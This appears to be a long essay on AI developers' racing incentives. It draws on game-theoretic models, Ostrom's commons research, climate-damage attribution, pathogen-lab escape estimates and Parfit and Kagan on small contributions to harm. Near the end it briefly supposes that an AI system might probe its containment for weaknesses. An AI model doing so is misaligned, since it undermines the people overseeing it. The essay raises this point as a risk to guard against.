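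How rivals respond when one lab slows down depends on the model. In Gan's, a small step back by one lab makes the others slow down if the prize is large enough relative to their other value, and speed up if it is smaller. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about one firm acting alone. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety should cause its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. But a company that can rewrite its own safety policy will find it hard to make such a commitment credible.

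### Whether more firms race harder

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first. When the same resources are spread over more firms, more of them go into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that they do this "because other firms are racing." A firm that left would still suffer any catastrophe the others caused, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

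A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are the worst case and that each additional competitor makes all of them more careful.

In Polborn's model, each firm chooses how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make a stronger product, but somewhere there is an unknown level beyond which disaster follows for everyone. Only the least restrained firm matters, since it is the one that would cross the line. If the risk rises steadily as restraints loosen, the chance of catastrophe in the best stable outcome is:

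P = 1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + v/N) / (αv)]

N is the number of firms, and v is how much the most eager firm values winning relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe. α measures how much a stronger product improves a firm's chance of winning. The table uses Polborn's example, in which v is 0.1.

| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe if strength matters moderately (α = 3) | Chance if strength matters greatly (α = 30) |
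|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Having more firms weakens each one's incentive to loosen its restraints, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while the firm's main loss stays the same. As Polborn puts it, "Dead is dead", no matter how many others die. A firm that loosens its restraints beyond everyone else's also creates all the extra risk itself, so it cannot blame most of the danger on others.

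Gan and Polborn agree about the contest but differ over the hazard. In both models, with N level firms, the effect of a small lead on a firm's chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which shrinks as firms join. In Gan's baseline, each new firm reduces the hazard that every existing firm is responsible for, so each has less reason to slow down.

Gan also tries a version in which each lab's own hazard stays the same regardless of how many other labs there are. The contest's part of the hurdle then peaks at three labs and falls afterwards, so adding more labs may make them race less hard, as in Polborn's model. But the total risk rises with every lab from one to five, because each brings a new source of danger. Which model to believe depends on the kind of catastrophe. Polborn's fits a single unknown line that is equally dangerous whoever crosses it. If each company's system has its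 own chance of escaping control, adding companies can raise the total risk even when each one is more careful.

In Polborn's earlier model, a firm can tighten its restraints without spending anything, and it gives up only product strength. In the 2026 model, safety and speed compete for the same scarce resources, so firms put less into safety when they have more competitors. The 2026 model therefore also implies that, with few firms in the market, giving each of them more resources can improve safety.

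Polborn's result is a weak argument for encouraging new developers, because a single developer would be safer than any number of competitors. The result also assumes that even the most eager firm would refuse a gamble with equal odds of winning the prize and catastrophe. If a stronger product is decisive enough, all the firms abandon restraint, however many there are. Total recklessness is always one stable outcome, because a firm that tightens its restraints alone falls behind without lowering the risk. Polborn is more pessimistic on this point than Gan, in whose model a lab that restrains itself alone achieves 27% of the common rule's benefit.

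### Why a worse catastrophe may not stop a race

It seems natural that firms would stop if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Two players are close to deploying AGI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize. Let W be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, q the chance that the system is safe, and D the damage to each player if it is not:

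- Payoff from deploying first: qW − (1 − q)D − I
- Payoff from letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − q)D

The expected damage, (1 − q)D, appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A player prefers to go first whenever qW is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that W is 100, I is 10, q is 90% and D is 1,000. Deploying first has an expected payoff of −20, while letting the rival deploy first has an expected payoff of −100. The player therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss and both players would have been better off with payoffs of zero. With these figures, deployment is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds 122, but the players rush to deploy once it exceeds 11. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the damage were ten times as large, the region would stretch from 11 to 1,122.

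The algebra is correct, but the result depends on what happens if a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Abraham and colleagues' model gives the same result once the rival is accelerating, which is why joining in gains a player 16 in both columns of their table. If waiting would instead keep the rival waiting too, the choice is between −20 and zero, and D matters a great deal. Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. The suicide region describes players who each expect the other to deploy regardless, and it leaves open whether fear of catastrophe could have prevented the race.

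D also matters again if the players differ in how safe they are. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. It then has an additional reason to go first, worth 10% of D. If D is 1,000, this "saviour premium" is 100, as much as the prize. The more such a player fears catastrophe, the sooner it wants to deploy. Every developer that justifies staying in the race by saying it is more careful is relying on this term. For a player that believes its rival is more careful, the same term is a reason to wait.

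Tan's model suggests sharing the prize as a remedy. If the second player received half of it, neither would gain anything by being first.

### When two firms can both hold back

In most of the models so far, firms choose only once. Real developers can watch each other and change course, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached.

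A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. The outcome depends on λ, the hazard the firms face if they race.

| Hazard from racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Pacing means that both firms advance no faster than safety research. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer to race, whatever the public thinks, so there is no dilemma between them. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, both would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to, which is again an assurance game. Above the upper cutoff, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while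 even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

A greater hazard therefore favours restraint here, the reverse of Tan's result, because a firm that slows down can change what its rival does next. Faster safety research also favours restraint. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. If it moves at nine-tenths of their top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and only pacing is stable.

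All this assumes each firm can see how capable the other's models are. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model internally and releasing it. During the delay a firm can build a lead in secret, and the longer the delay, the more tempting that is. Racing can persist whatever the delay, but at intermediate hazards pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can never restart once they stop. They find that slow detection can lead both firms to race until disaster is certain. Each would like both to stop, but neither wants to stop first. The same happens at any speed of detection if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops.

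Faster monitoring does not always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy an agreement to stop together, and only a larger improvement restores it. To make monitoring fast enough, firms that already test unreleased models for months would have to let their rivals, or an inspector, see what they are building well before the public does.

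## How far the comparison with emissions and shared resources holds

Firms that race even though they would all prefer a slower pace are in much the same position as herders who share a pasture. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the pasture a standard example in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing.

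Suppose, with invented figures, that ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $150 of damage, which all ten bear equally. The owner gains $100 and loses $15, so adding the cow pays. If all ten herders add one, each gains $100 and loses $150. Hardin concluded that people who may use a commons freely will ruin it. He proposed private ownership, or restrictions imposed with the users' agreement.

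### Ostrom's conditions

Hardin assumed that the herders never make rules of their own. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, found many fishers, farmers and forest users who had made such rules and kept to them for generations. In Nepal, she and her colleagues compared irrigation systems run by farmers with systems run by the government. The farmers' systems were generally in better repair, distributed water more equally and produced more rice.

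Ostrom found broad conditions that lasting systems tended to meet and failed ones did not, and AI developers meet only some of them. She had first looked for particular rules that all the successful groups shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place. Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed over 100 studies, and two-thirds of them supported her list of conditions.

| Ostrom's condition | Do leading AI developers meet it? |
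|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | Partly. Few companies can train the most capable models, but they cannot keep newcomers out |
| The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more pay more | Mostly not. The companies earn the revenue, and much of the harm would fall on others |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | No. Each company writes its own safety policy |
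| Monitors who answer to the users watch both the users and the resource | Weakly. Companies sometimes test each other's models, but nobody measures the total risk |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated violations | Not among the companies themselves |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Hardly. A company that doubts a rival's safeguards has no obvious place to take the dispute |
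| The government accepts the users' right to make rules | Largely, in the United States, where the White House Accord is voluntary |
| Large systems have several layers of rules | Barely. Developers work in several countries under few shared rules |

The third condition is the hardest for the companies to meet by themselves. In a fishing village, the people who overfish also go hungry as a result, so an agreement among them protects nearly everyone affected. An agreement among five AI companies could suit all five and still leave the public with more risk than it would accept.

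Being few does give the companies an advantage, because they can talk to each other. Ostrom and her colleagues tested how much talking helps in a laboratory game where eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The group earned most if it put 36 tokens into the shared resource, and standard theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64. Players who could not communicate put in more than 64. Players who could meet and chose to set up their own fines earned 90% of the maximum.

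But those players learned the group's total after every round, so they knew when someone had broken the agreement. They could also recover from a bad round in the next one. AI developers have no measure of total risk, and they could not learn from a catastrophe and try again.

The comparison also depends on what the shared resource is. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Ostrom's principles to AI models that a community owns. Using such a model costs nothing and leaves it intact for others, but building it remains expensive, so the danger is free-riding. When several companies have dangerous models, the shared resource is the public's safety, and each company's risk uses up part of the total risk the public would tolerate.

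### When a small group cooperates

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models researchers who work in groups, such as laboratories, and decide whether to follow an ethics guideline. A researcher who follows it gives up a fraction c of what they have. If too few members of a group follow it, then with probability r everyone in that group loses a fraction m. Researchers tend to copy colleagues who are doing better.

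From these payoffs, following the guideline pays on average only if:

c < r × m × (the chance that one researcher's choice decides whether the group succeeds)

Suppose a group of researchers succeeds if at least half of them follow the guideline, and each has a 50% chance of following it. One researcher's choice decides the outcome 37.5% of the time in a group of five and 17.6% of the time in a group of twenty. In a very large group it almost never does, so nobody has a selfish reason to make the sacrifice the guideline requires. LaCroix and Mohseni accordingly find that cooperation is more likely when groups are small, when cooperating requires little sacrifice, when people think failure would do serious harm, and when success needs fewer cooperators. They recommend that reformers work through small, independent groups.

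This advice does not carry over well to catastrophic risk. In the model, a group that fails harms only its own members. But a system that escaped from one AI company could harm everyone, so dividing the developers into small groups would not protect the careful ones.

Preventing a catastrophe may also require every company to cooperate, because one careless company can be enough to cause it. In a group of five, one company's restraint then makes the difference only if the other four also hold back. If each of the four independently holds back half the time, all four do so in 6% of cases. If each holds back nine times out of ten, all four do so in 66%. Having few companies therefore helps much more when they already trust each other, as in the assurance game.

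### Tracing heat damage to one company

An AI developer is more like a large fossil-fuel producer than a single driver, because a large producer's emissions are big enough to make a measurable difference to the climate. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) traces 57% of all human carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 to 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. The 14 largest account for 30%, about as much as the other 166 together. The producers include whole national industries, such as China's coal sector, and companies such as ExxonMobil.

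Researchers can now estimate what one producer's emissions have cost, which has given new support to lawsuits over climate damage. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, do this for extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. They count the emissions from burning a company's fuel as well as from producing it, and then work in three steps:

1. They run a simple climate model with all the world's emissions, and again without one company's. The difference is the warming that the company caused. For Chevron it was about 0.025°C by 2020.
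2. They use results from more detailed climate models to convert this into a change in the temperature of each region's five hottest days of the year.
3. They apply a measured relationship between such heat and economic growth to estimate the income each region lost.

| Producer | Estimated losses from extreme heat, 1991–2020 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion | $0.85–3.64 trillion |
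| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion | $0.83–3.55 trillion |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion | $0.79–3.57 trillion |
| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion | $0.77–3.43 trillion |
| BP | $1.45 trillion | $0.59–2.60 trillion |
| All 111 producers studied | $28 trillion | $12–49 trillion |

Chevron could truthfully say that it caused less than 2.5% of the warming, but a small share of a very large harm can still be nearly two trillion dollars. An AI developer that gives its share only as a percentage of the total similarly leaves out how large that share is in absolute terms.

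These figures are last-in contributions, but they add up to only slightly less than the total because losses grow almost linearly with emissions. Callahan and Mankin find that each additional percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion in losses.

Quilcaille and colleagues studied 213 heatwaves, whose probability does not rise linearly with emissions. They therefore calculated each producer's contribution twice, first by removing its emissions from the actual world and then by adding them to a world without any of the 180 producers. They then averaged the two results. For heatwaves, these averages add up to roughly the producers' combined contribution.

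This shortcut would also work for ten AI firms that each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The firms' averages sum to 9.57%, and the true total is 9.56%. It fails for ten firms at 50%, where the averages sum to 250%, because it averages over only the first and last places in the order of arrival, while the Shapley value averages over every place. Methods from climate research can therefore safely be applied to AI while the risks are small, but not when several firms are each likely to cause the same disaster.

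### Where emissions and AI risk differ

Emissions are much easier to measure than a developer's share of AI risk. Researchers multiply a company's production by the known emissions from each type of fuel, and the figures go back more than a century. The upper estimate of the damage caused by Chevron is about four and a half times the lower one, a wide but still useful range. There is no comparable unit for the risk an AI developer creates. Counting its users or computing power would measure its size, but not how well it guards its models.

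How much harm to assign to a company depends on judgement as well as measurement. In Callahan and Mankin's example, a producer responsible for 5% of global emissions caused $4.2 trillion in damage if they count emissions from 1850, but $2.5 trillion if they start in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change. Choosing the starting year is a judgement about responsibility, much like choosing the baseline for an AI model's marginal risk.

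Heat damage builds up across many years and places. Accidents with AI products can build up in the same way, but a pandemic or an escaped system could arrive as one event, with little earlier harm to warn anyone. Climate damage also comes through separate disasters, however. Quilcaille and colleagues find that even the smallest of their 180 producers, Elgaugol, made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely as they were before industrialisation. Such a heatwave may still be rare. If it originally had a one-in-a-billion chance each year, a 10,000-fold increase raises the chance to one in 100,000.

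Emissions are harder to undo than some AI harms, though other AI harms are harder to tolerate. Much of the carbon dioxide a company has released will stay in the air for centuries, even if the company closes tomorrow. An AI company can withdraw a model from its own servers within a day, which will stop the accidents that model causes. But it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and it may not be able to recall a system that has escaped.

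The two industries also differ in how much of the harm falls on those who profit. Gazprom, Chevron, ExxonMobil and BP have their headquarters in countries that extreme heat has harmed relatively little, while the five largest producers' emissions have cut yearly income per person by more than 1% across much of the tropics. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill AI executives too, so they have a stronger selfish reason for caution than oil executives do. That reason does not apply to harms that mostly affect other people, such as bad medical advice. In both industries, customers also benefit. Callahan and Mankin leave out the prosperity that fossil fuels have produced, so their figures alone are not enough to tell whether a company did more harm than good.

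The most important difference is what happens when one party holds back. If an oil company leaves its oil in the ground, the price rises slightly and other companies sell more, which cancels part of the benefit. Callahan and Mankin hold the oil trade constant in their calculations. Their $1.98 trillion is therefore the damage from Chevron's emissions, not the amount the world would have saved if Chevron had never existed.

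Misusers who switch between AI models create the same problem. Loss of control creates it only if rivals respond to one company's restraint by racing harder. In Gan's main example, they slow down instead.

### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

For loss of control, a better comparison may be laboratories that make dangerous viruses spread more easily in order to study them. There are few such laboratories, each has its own chance of an accident, and one accident could harm the whole world. Closing one laboratory does not make an accident at another more likely, unless the research moves there.

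In 2013, 22 virologists announced that they wanted to create forms of the H7N9 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, estimated the chance of at least one escape if ten laboratories did this research for ten years. US records for 2004 to 2010 showed four infections of laboratory workers that went undetected or unreported at the time. About 292 registered laboratories operated during those seven years, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years, so the chance of an escape was about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories over ten years, the chance of at least one escape is 18%.

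Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that an escaped virus would start a pandemic at between 1% and 30%, depending mainly on how contagious it is. Their worst case uses an official estimate that a planned laboratory in Kansas had a 70% chance of a release over 50 years, or about 2.4% a year. At that rate, ten laboratories would have a 91% chance of at least one escape in ten years. Multiplying this by the 30% upper estimate gives a 27% chance of a pandemic.

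That last estimate is too low on its own assumptions because it allows for only one escape. At 2.4% a year per laboratory, ten laboratories would have an average of 2.4 escapes in ten years, each with a 30% chance of starting a pandemic, so the chance of at least one pandemic is 51%. However, the Kansas assessment was about foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock, and its release rate may be a poor guide to how often laboratory workers catch influenza.

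Other researchers have reached very different estimates. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments of this kind, quotes two. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier used the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and concluded that the laboratory would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. The table converts the estimates to a common scale with the formula for independent risks.

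| Basis of the estimate | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year | Chance from ten laboratories over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| US infection records, with a 1–30% chance that an escape spreads | 0.002–0.06% | 0.2–5.8% |
| Release rate from the Kansas assessment, with a 30% chance of spread | 0.72% | 51% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.01–0.1% | 1–9.5% |
| Fouchier | 1 in 33 billion | 0.0000003% |

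Fouchier's estimate is over three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The estimates differ partly because the record contains so few relevant events. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) write in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* that US laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 involved an infection, and none of those infections killed anyone or spread to another person, so estimates of onward spread and deaths have to come from models.

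The other part is how far to believe a laboratory's account of its own precautions. Officials later revised the Kansas figure from 70% over 50 years to 0.11%. The National Research Council reviewed the revision and objected that it relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". Klotz and Sylvester trusted the reviewers more than the officials because the reviewers had no stake in the result. The same doubt applies to AI companies that assess their own safeguards, and outsiders have a much shorter record to check.

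An estimate can also start from a whole country's research. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidents in US research of this kind have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. The paper doubles that figure to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the research happens elsewhere, which gives a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. A US regulator that looked only at accidents in its own country would count an eighth of that risk.

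Laboratory safety rules, like AI companies' policies, overlook total risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators, funders and laboratory managers often concentrate on the risk to a laboratory's own workers rather than the total risk to society. That total can grow as laboratories are added, even if no laboratory becomes more dangerous. The number of laboratories at the highest safety level rose from 38 in about 2010 to 51 in 2023, with 15 more planned.

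Cohen and colleagues also provide figures for comparing one laboratory's caution with a rule for all laboratories. They cite an estimate by Klotz that 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu had a 2.5% chance of causing a pandemic over five years. In their own simulations, which use a virus similar to the original strain of Covid-19, an infected worker starts an outbreak of at least 50 cases 42% of the time. Testing workers weekly lowers that to 20–30%, depending on test accuracy and how quickly infected workers isolate.

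If the chance of a pandemic fell in the same proportion, weekly testing at all 14 laboratories would lower it from 2.5% to between 1.2% and 1.8%. Testing at one laboratory would lower it only to about 2.4%, but no other laboratory's behaviour would cancel that reduction, and each additional laboratory that tested weekly would lower the chance by about the same amount.

### Which comparison fits which harm

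The comparison with emissions works well for AI accidents, because the harm adds up across users much as emissions add up across tonnes of fuel. But a faulty AI product is easier to repair than the atmosphere, so a developer has less excuse for letting the damage accumulate.

For misuse, the comparison with oil explains why one developer's withdrawal may achieve little, but it is a poor guide to what to limit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so it makes sense to cap the total and let emitters trade permits. Attackers, however, can choose which model to use, so ten well-guarded models may be less dangerous than a single badly guarded one. Hirshleifer's sea wall is a better comparison, because its lowest stretch determines how well it prevents flooding. Ostrom's work is also useful, because the companies need a way to find and correct any one of them that lets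 its safeguards weaken.

The risk of losing control of an AI system most closely resembles the risk of an escape from the pathogen laboratories. But the laboratory calculations assume that the chance of an accident is the same every year, which is doubtful when a developer replaces its models with more capable ones every few months. An AI system might also look for weaknesses in its containment, which a virus does not do. Several years without an escape are therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI developer than for a laboratory, and multiplying a past accident rate by the number of developers could understate the total risk.

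## Whether an act can be wrong if it makes almost no difference

If a developer has honestly estimated its added risk and found it to be small, the small-share argument depends on its third premise, that only the difference the developer makes should guide its decision. Philosophers have argued about that premise since the 1970s, mostly with examples about food, pain and voting. Some reject it, while others accept it but deny that it excuses much, because even a small chance of causing a vast harm counts heavily.

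The premise comes most naturally to consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, but it causes a problem for them. As *What Is the Point of Helping?* explains, if no single act makes a difference, the effects of an act seem to give nobody a reason to refrain. Everyone then goes ahead, and together they cause the bad outcome.

### Glover's bandits

In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, so each has plainly harmed someone. By the following week the bandits have moral doubts and change their method. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit can now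 say that he did nobody any noticeable harm.

Glover answered that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit does a hundredth of the harm of losing a lunch to each of a hundred villagers, which adds up to one stolen lunch per bandit, the same as the week before. Glover applied this principle only to harms that come in degrees, so it suits AI accidents, which add up across users, better than a single disaster that either happens or doesn't.

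Glover also discussed the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. A scientist who disapproves of chemical and biological weapons might be offered a job developing them, knowing that an equally good scientist will otherwise take the job and develop the same weapons. Glover thought that a consequentialist should first look for side effects that the excuse leaves out, such as how one person's decision encourages others. If there are none, the remaining objection is to being the person who does it. Glover associated this objection with Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover was wary of making that an absolute rule, since people who follow it may protect their own record at other people's expense.

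Side effects matter more than usual for AI developers because some of their policies explicitly take rivals' actions into account. If a developer weakens its safeguards because one rival has done so, the next developer can cite two examples.

"Someone else will do it" also often means that someone else will do it later. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a capable model creates a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills ten million people, and that a rival would release an equivalent model six months later. The developer that releases first adds half a year of that risk, or 50,000 expected deaths, even if it is right about the rival.

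### Parfit on what people do together

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) has a chapter on what Parfit called mistakes in moral mathematics. One mistake is to choose an act by looking at your share of the total benefit a group produces. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people are ready to stand on a platform, which is enough to raise the lift that will save them. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The fifth should save the ten, who would otherwise die, because the four can save all the miners without help. But if the five shared the credit equally, joining would count as saving twenty miners, and so would wrongly seem better than saving ten people.

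Using the Shapley value would lead to the same bad decision, since it would also assign each of the five rescuers credit for twenty lives. It may be a fair way to divide responsibility, but someone deciding what to do needs to compare what will happen if they act with what will happen if they don't.

Parfit defines harm by that comparison, so an act harms people only if they would have been better off had the person acted differently. This definition resembles the third premise of the small-share argument, but Parfit denies that an act must harm someone to be wrong. In his simplest case, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did. If an act had to make a difference to be wrong, neither would have acted wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd. He proposes that an act can be wrong because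 it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

His best-known case resembles Glover's. A thousand torturers each used to torment a different victim by turning a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns all thousand victims' switches once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

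Parfit offers two explanations of why these "Harmless Torturers" still act wrongly. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If so, each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, which adds up to as much pain as he caused when he had one victim. The second is that the torturers together cause great suffering, whether or not any one of them makes it worse.

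Parfit believes unnoticeable harms are real, but he prefers to rely on the second explanation because fewer people dispute it. Suppose only one torturer comes to work, on a day when natural causes have already put the victims in about as much pain as five hundred turns would. The torturer presses the button once. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but he knows many people who disagree. Those people can still condemn the thousand torturers for what they do together.

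### Which developers belong to the group

If people can act wrongly by belonging to a group that does harm, we need a way to tell who is in the group. Parfit defines it as the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the shooting case, that is the two shooters. He specifies the smallest set because the man would also have survived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and nobody would blame Astaire.

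This definition works well when an attacker needs only one of ten equally useful, poorly guarded AI models. Only withdrawing all ten would stop the attack, so the smallest group is all ten developers, and none of them can excuse itself by pointing to the other nine.

The definition works less well when a result needs several contributors but not all of them. Suppose all five rescuers stand on the platform, though four would be enough. The miners would have died if any two had stayed away, and five people make ten different pairs, so there is no single smallest group. For such cases, Parfit says that someone who believes a group already has enough members to do all the good it can has no moral reason to join. He states this rule only for benefits. If it also held for harms, a developer that arrived after nine others could use it as an excuse.

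Whether someone belongs to a group that together does harm can also depend on why they acted. In another pair of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. If Y would have killed him anyway, X and Y together harm him and both act wrongly. But suppose Y kills the man only because he is already dying, and killing him is the only way to save someone else's life. Then X alone is the murderer, and Y does what he ought to do.

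A developer might compare itself to the second Y. It would have to show that it went ahead only because its rivals' models had already made the harm unavoidable, and that going ahead did great good. If two developers each say they went ahead only because of the other, the excuse may fail for both. Suppose they were in an assurance game, where each would have held back if it had seen the other do so. Either one could then have kept both from going ahead by visibly holding back at the start, so each made the whole difference to the outcome.

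In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) raises a more general doubt about group duties. A person is only a member of a group, so it is unclear how the group's duty becomes that person's. It is also unclear what the person should do when the two duties conflict. The whole industry may have a duty to stop, but one developer may still have to decide what to do while the others carry on.

### A small chance of causing a large harm

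Kagan's own solution does without groups. Suppose a butcher sells chickens from a factory farm and orders a new crate of 25 whenever 25 have been sold. Most purchases have no effect on the farm. But a shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens:

1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The expected harm from one purchase is therefore one chicken's suffering, which is also the average harm per purchase. If that suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal, the shopper shouldn't buy the chicken.

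Whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on who buys the 25th chicken. If the butcher sells 67 chickens, no customer made a difference, because 66 sales would also have led to two new crates. If the butcher sells exactly 50, every customer made a difference, because 49 sales would have led to only one.

The same reasoning applies when nobody knows how many developers must act to cause a harm. Suppose each of ten developers is deciding whether to drop a safeguard, and a disaster will kill a million people if enough of them do. The number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. However many of the others drop the safeguard, one more developer doing so has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering the disaster. Its expected harm is therefore 100,000 deaths, a tenth of the total.

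Parfit had already argued against ignoring small chances. He cited an estimate, which he said several writers shared, that a voter in a large, closely contested state had about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a US presidential election. Because the result affected two hundred million Americans, voting was worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gave up to vote.

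He also imagined nuclear engineers who ignored any chance of catastrophe as low as one in a million. Suppose a hundred reactors each have a thousand components, and every component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. After ten days the engineers have taken that chance a million times, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Yet every engineer could say that the chance of a given component causing a catastrophe that day was negligible.

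### When buffers absorb the effect

Kagan's calculation assumes the shopper has no idea how close sales are to the next order. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know more than that, and that this knowledge can make the chance of causing harm far smaller than the average implies.

In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour burns the rest as fuel. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. Sales have never come near 18,000, so one purchase has almost no chance of taking them past it. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected effect of a purchase would be 1/200,000 of an extra shirt. Kagan's reasoning might seem to give a much larger effect of one extra shirt on average, from a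 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more.

Budolfson thinks that real supply chains contain many such buffers. Shops throw away some meat or sell it for pet food, and ranchers often raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, regardless of small changes in price. One customer's decision is therefore likely to have no effect on how many cattle are raised. People may know that a buffer exists without knowing its exact size, and that knowledge is enough to make the average effect a poor guide to the expected effect of one purchase.

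This is a good objection to using the average automatically, but it excuses AI developers less than it excuses meat-eaters. The ten developers in the safeguard example might have good evidence that at least eight would have to drop the safeguard to cause a disaster, and that only two or three will. The chance that one more developer triggers the disaster might then be one in 10,000 instead of one in ten. The expected harm from that developer dropping the safeguard would fall from 100,000 deaths to 100, which is still far too many to ignore.

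Knowing how the harm comes about can also raise the estimate. If seven developers have already dropped the safeguard and the eighth will probably trigger the disaster, the eighth's expected harm is close to a million deaths, ten times the average.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes a different reply to Budolfson. It argues that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are equally reasons for the whole group not to bother, so what each should do does not conflict with what all should do. This may be true of some buffers, but it is not true of ten interchangeable AI models, because withdrawing all ten removes the danger even though withdrawing one achieves nothing.

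### Helping without making the difference

Julia Nefsky rejects Kagan and Budolfson's shared assumption that an act must have some chance of making a difference for its effects to count in its favour. In a summary of her work (*Featured Philosop-her*, 2016), she argues that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. She also thinks that some causal contributions are superfluous and so don't help.

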